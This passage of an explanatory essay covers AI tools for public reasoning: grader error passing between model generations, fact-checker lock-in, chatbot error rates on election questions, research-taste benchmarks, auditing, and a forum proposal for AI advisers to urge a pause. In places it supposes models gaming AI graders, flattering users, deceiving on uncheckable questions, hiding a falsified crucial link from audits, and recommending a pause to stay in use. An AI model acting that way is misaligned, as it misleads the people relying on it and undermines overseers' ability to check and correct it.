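The company may next train an AI grader to imitate the ratings, because human raters are slow and expensive. RAND, an American research institute, found that its best AI grader did at least as well as a small group of non-experts, for a tiny fraction of the time and money. If graders train assistants and those assistants help to build new graders, mistakes can pass from one generation to the next. Suppose 10 per cent of the first grader's judgements are wrong. If each generation corrects half of the errors it inherits and adds 2 percentage points of its own, the error rate falls towards 4 per cent. If the error rate instead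 rises by half with each generation, it exceeds 50 per cent after four. Forethought calls this a regress problem and has no clear picture of a solution.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks he sees something like this in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. He writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and the users he describes had at least noticed the problem.

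Some of the mistakes Forethought fears would be enormous. People might hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are. A tool could cause such a mistake without seeking power. An AI system that did seek power could also deliberately mislead people on the questions they couldn't check.

The danger is smallest in forecasting. If an assistant keeps predicting that lenders will stay in small towns and they keep leaving, its errors will be clear within a year or two. Forethought therefore expects AI to improve forecasting tools without severe ground-truth problems. But the outcome of a forecast for 2050 will come too late to correct the forecaster. And if people trust a forecaster enough, its forecasts can change events, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money. Forethought thinks this second problem is still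 a long way off.

In conceptual research, by contrast, no later event will show whether an answer clarified the question or just satisfied the people who asked it. For example, the finance committee might ask whether the legislature has lost control of the economy or has only delegated some decisions. An assistant could propose a new definition of control that makes the members feel they finally understand the matter, whether or not they do. Forethought thinks people are bad at telling the difference at the time, so training an assistant on their reactions would be especially risky for conceptual research.

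### How a poor tool could keep its place

*Trust lock-in* happens when the public keeps trusting an early tool because it is already established, even though it does not deserve that trust. Suppose a finance ministry adopts the first decent AI fact-checker. Newspapers quote it because the ministry uses it, and voters trust it because the newspapers quote it. Two years later, a rival company offers a better one. The ministry uses its existing fact-checker to compare the two, and the comparison favours the existing one, whose maker earns money from renewals. Forethought thinks this may be more likely than deliberate deception, in which someone with an agenda presents a propaganda tool as neutral.

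Forethought's main concern about tools that track misinformation is lock-in, where an early leader keeps its users even when a better tool appears. Web users left the search engine AltaVista for Google within a few years, but they could see for themselves that Google's results were better. It is harder to see that one fact-checker is more truthful than another. Forethought also expects automation to make the problem more urgent. A good fact-checker now requires editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but an automated one would depend more on computing power, which is available to anyone who can pay.

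Forethought still wants people to deploy early versions, even if they aren't very good yet. Some tool will come first anyway, and it might be a bad one if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back. This is reasonable if careful builders know their own tool is better, but they face the same shortage of ground truth as everyone else. A legislature could reduce the danger by committing in advance to compare suppliers every two years, using questions none of them had seen.

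Forethought is also somewhat worried about *epistemic dependence*, in which people lose the ability to judge for themselves because AI does the judging. The studies of doctors and students give mixed evidence on whether this is happening. Another worry is that whoever has the best tools could use them to gain money or political influence, then use those to stay ahead.

### Whether societies correct themselves

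Finnveden argued in 2024 that early choices about these tools could last. In *AI for Epistemics: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Forethought adds two ways AI could push a society further in whichever direction it starts. AI models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so they can repeat those models' mistakes. People also learn what to expect from the first assistants they use, and may come to demand more of what they are used to, whether that is honest correction or flattery.

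Forethought finds similar feedback loops in history. During the Scientific Revolution, good methods helped people find better ones, but cults often cut members off from friends and relatives who ask questions. These examples show that such loops exist, but most cults stay small, and the examples don't show how often a loop takes over a whole society.

Several forces have kept the loops in check. Deceiving a country takes many willing helpers, and as the lies get worse, more people refuse to help or start to resist. Good standards take constant effort, which people neglect when all seems well. Liars also become subtler as fact-checking improves, and readers who no longer trust the news look for other ways to check it. Understanding and deception both have limits, too. Some events are too complicated for anyone to predict, and even a determined propagandist has trouble hiding empty shops from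 people who buy food.

Forethought accepts that these forces will eventually stop a loop, but thinks AI could let it run much further first. AI can replace the willing helpers, and it can change what people read faster than people and institutions can adapt. People who see the world mainly through AI assistants may also meet fewer outside views. Forethought suspects that a decline could outpace people's ability to adapt more easily than an improvement could. But some tools favour the defence. Politicians may learn to avoid phrases that a tool would flag as misleading, but faking the whole trail of sources behind a claim is hard.

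One reader replied that most of the task may be getting people to want accurate beliefs. Even the best tool for tracing provenance would do little for a legislator who never uses it. When people feel threatened, the reader argued, they often say and even believe what keeps them on good terms with their allies. A flood of convincing fakes can make this worse, since people may correctly conclude that the truth is hard to find and stop looking.

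### What present models get wrong

Leading AI services still make mistakes on plain facts. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven of them for the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, before the midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 per cent, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. When the testers asked in Spanish, 32 per cent of the replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

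Accuracy varied more by service than by question. On questions about voting, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of all clear errors.

In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) had reported a study of four chatbots in which nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained a factual error. Across all its questions, Gardner's nonprofit found a clear factual error in only 5.1 per cent of answers, or 10.9 per cent when it also counted misleading claims. The two tests used different questions and services, so the gap doesn't show how much the models had improved. Both were fairly easy to mark because election offices publish the rules, but there is no published answer to check against for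 a question such as how last spring's subsidy affected food prices.

A model that declines to answer when it lacks a fact is safer for someone who can't check its answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) measures how often models guess instead. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59 per cent of these cases, although only one model in the comparison had more factual knowledge. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, guessed in 55 per cent.

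Suppose one assistant knows the answers to 70 of a committee's 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest. It gives 88 answers, of which 18 are false. Another assistant knows only 50 of the answers but guesses wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest, so it gives 52 answers, of which 2 are false. The first assistant knows more, but about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with one in 26 of the second's.

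It is harder to test whether a model can judge ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. There was no outcome to compare the answers with, so the test used the preferences of experienced researchers. Groups of four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the results for almost all the models were compatible with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6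 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to talk to one another and the models had not. Before talking, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. A member of the *TASTE* team accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the question. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. *TASTE* is therefore modest evidence that models judge research badly, and better evidence that ground truth for such questions is hard to find.

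Models seem to do better on questions that experiments can settle. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses in which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline at directing experimental research. In Hall and Myers's own test, on political science, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

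### Checking what nobody can follow

Tools that explain the world are meant for a society that can no longer follow events, but such a society may be equally unable to check the tools. If a finance committee can't work out whether a subsidy lowered food prices, it also can't tell whether an AI system's explanation of those prices is right. The committee can ask another AI system to check the explanation, but then it has to decide whether to trust that system.

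People don't have to understand everything, though. They could test a tool on questions whose answers they know, and rely on it elsewhere if it does well. The weakness of this approach is that good results on questions people can check may not carry over to questions they can't. *TASTE* and the tests of experimental research used different tasks, but together they suggest that a model can be good at the first kind and mediocre at the second.

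Some checks work even when nobody knows the right answer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that many models change their choice between two options when a tester swaps the order. A committee clerk could ask each such question in both orders and ignore any answer that changed. This would catch an erratic tool, but not a consistently biased one.

Forethought wants tools to be open to audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Suppose a report on the subsidy relies on 10,000 links between claims and sources, and the committee's staff check 300 at random. If 1 per cent of the links are wrong, staff have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If a single link is wrong and the whole conclusion depends on it, their chance of finding it is 3 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at exposing careless tools, but would probably miss a deceptive one that falsified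 only a crucial link. Staff would do better to start with the links that matter most, but they might have to rely on the tool to identify them.

Independent evaluation is useful partly because companies also evaluate their own models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first said the model had a hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) of 4.2 per cent. About three hours later, the figure was changed to 2 per cent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures reflected its best estimate of performance. That may be true, but readers had to take the company's word for it.

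Tests run by outsiders have problems too. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on AI benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). If testers publish their questions, developers can train models on them. In September Artificial Analysis added more private questions to its index to prevent this, and by late October 60 per cent of the index came from tests with private questions or answers. When questions are private, the public has to trust the tester, which conflicts with the aim of letting anyone audit everything. Testers could ease the conflict by publishing each set of questions once they stop using it.

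A high overall score may also be a poor guide to how well a tool does a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. A legislature would learn more by testing tools on its own past questions.

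Rival tools can check one another only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 32 questions, and the committee can look harder at those. Of the 68 answers they agree on, about 4 are wrong, or 6 per cent. Now suppose they learned from much the same text and share 15 of their mistakes. The committee sees more agreement, because they disagree on only 10 questions, but 15 of the 90 answers they agree on are wrong, or 17 per cent.

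There are early signs that different AI models share leanings. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' ideas about what to study next with those in 19 machine-learning papers. Different models shared some of the preferences that set them apart from the human researchers. The study covers only 80 comparisons and doesn't assume the humans' choices were right, but it suggests that buying models from three companies may not provide three independent opinions.

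The remaining proposal is to have the right people build the tools. A builder makes thousands of small choices about design, price and access, and a company funded by advertising will make some of them differently from a public library. Forethought would like builders with both large budgets and public-spirited aims, but doubts that many exist. It suggests that poorer organisations with better incentives concentrate on publicly testing other people's tools, which costs less than building their own. Testing works best where there are known correct answers to check against. For other questions, Forethought wants people to start collecting examples of good human judgement now, because AI may not be able to speed that up later. The discussions in *TASTE* are a small example. After talking, the researchers who felt strongly confident reached 68 per cent agreement with others.

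### Leaving the judgement to AI

Forethought expects that the quality of AI systems' reasoning will eventually matter more than the quality of people's. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on an online forum, makes a hopeful case that AI advisers who reason well could help society avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems. The advisers would analyse policy for decision-makers throughout society. They should recognise such an explosion as dangerous and warn against it, and people could then agree to hold back. The plan assumes that the advisers are powerful but not superhuman, and at least somewhat aligned.

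The writer builds on Wei Dai's suggestion that AI with enough strategic skill might realise it isn't yet good enough at alignment or philosophy to proceed safely, and help people arrange a pause. He also cites David Mannheim's point that AI systems doing this research would be building their own replacements. This gives them a reason to oppose the explosion, but it also makes their advice harder to interpret, since they might recommend a pause either because the danger is real or because a pause would keep them in use.

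The post describes three ways the plan could fail. Developers could train their systems not to express worries about AI development. Advisers could tell people what they want to hear, unlike a good doctor, who puts the patient's health first. Or different groups could listen to different advisers, and some would hold back while others raced ahead. To prevent this last failure, the writer wants shared institutions, such as structured debates between AI systems. He thinks people could steer these institutions more easily than they could perfect any single model.

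A commenter asked whether anyone could make AI reason well about strategy or philosophy, where data is scarce, without making it more capable in general. If not, improving its reasoning in these areas could be dangerous, because the more capable AI might arrive before people had solved alignment.

The plan also gives up much of what the tools were supposed to defend. People who follow advice they cannot assess keep the right to decide, but they have lost the ability to decide well, even if the advice happens to be right. The finance committee was already in that position with its Monday summary. If the adviser later began giving different advice, either on its own or because its owner had altered it, the members would have no grounds for objecting.

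How much this matters depends on the advice. A patient can sensibly obey a doctor's warning not to drive tonight without understanding the blood test, but she should want a much fuller explanation before giving the doctor control of her bank account for life. Letting AI systems run the courts is closer to handing over the bank account than pausing AI development is, because people can use a pause to find out whether it was necessary. But a country that paused on its adviser's word could fall behind a neighbour whose adviser recommended continuing, and neither legislature would know which adviser was right.
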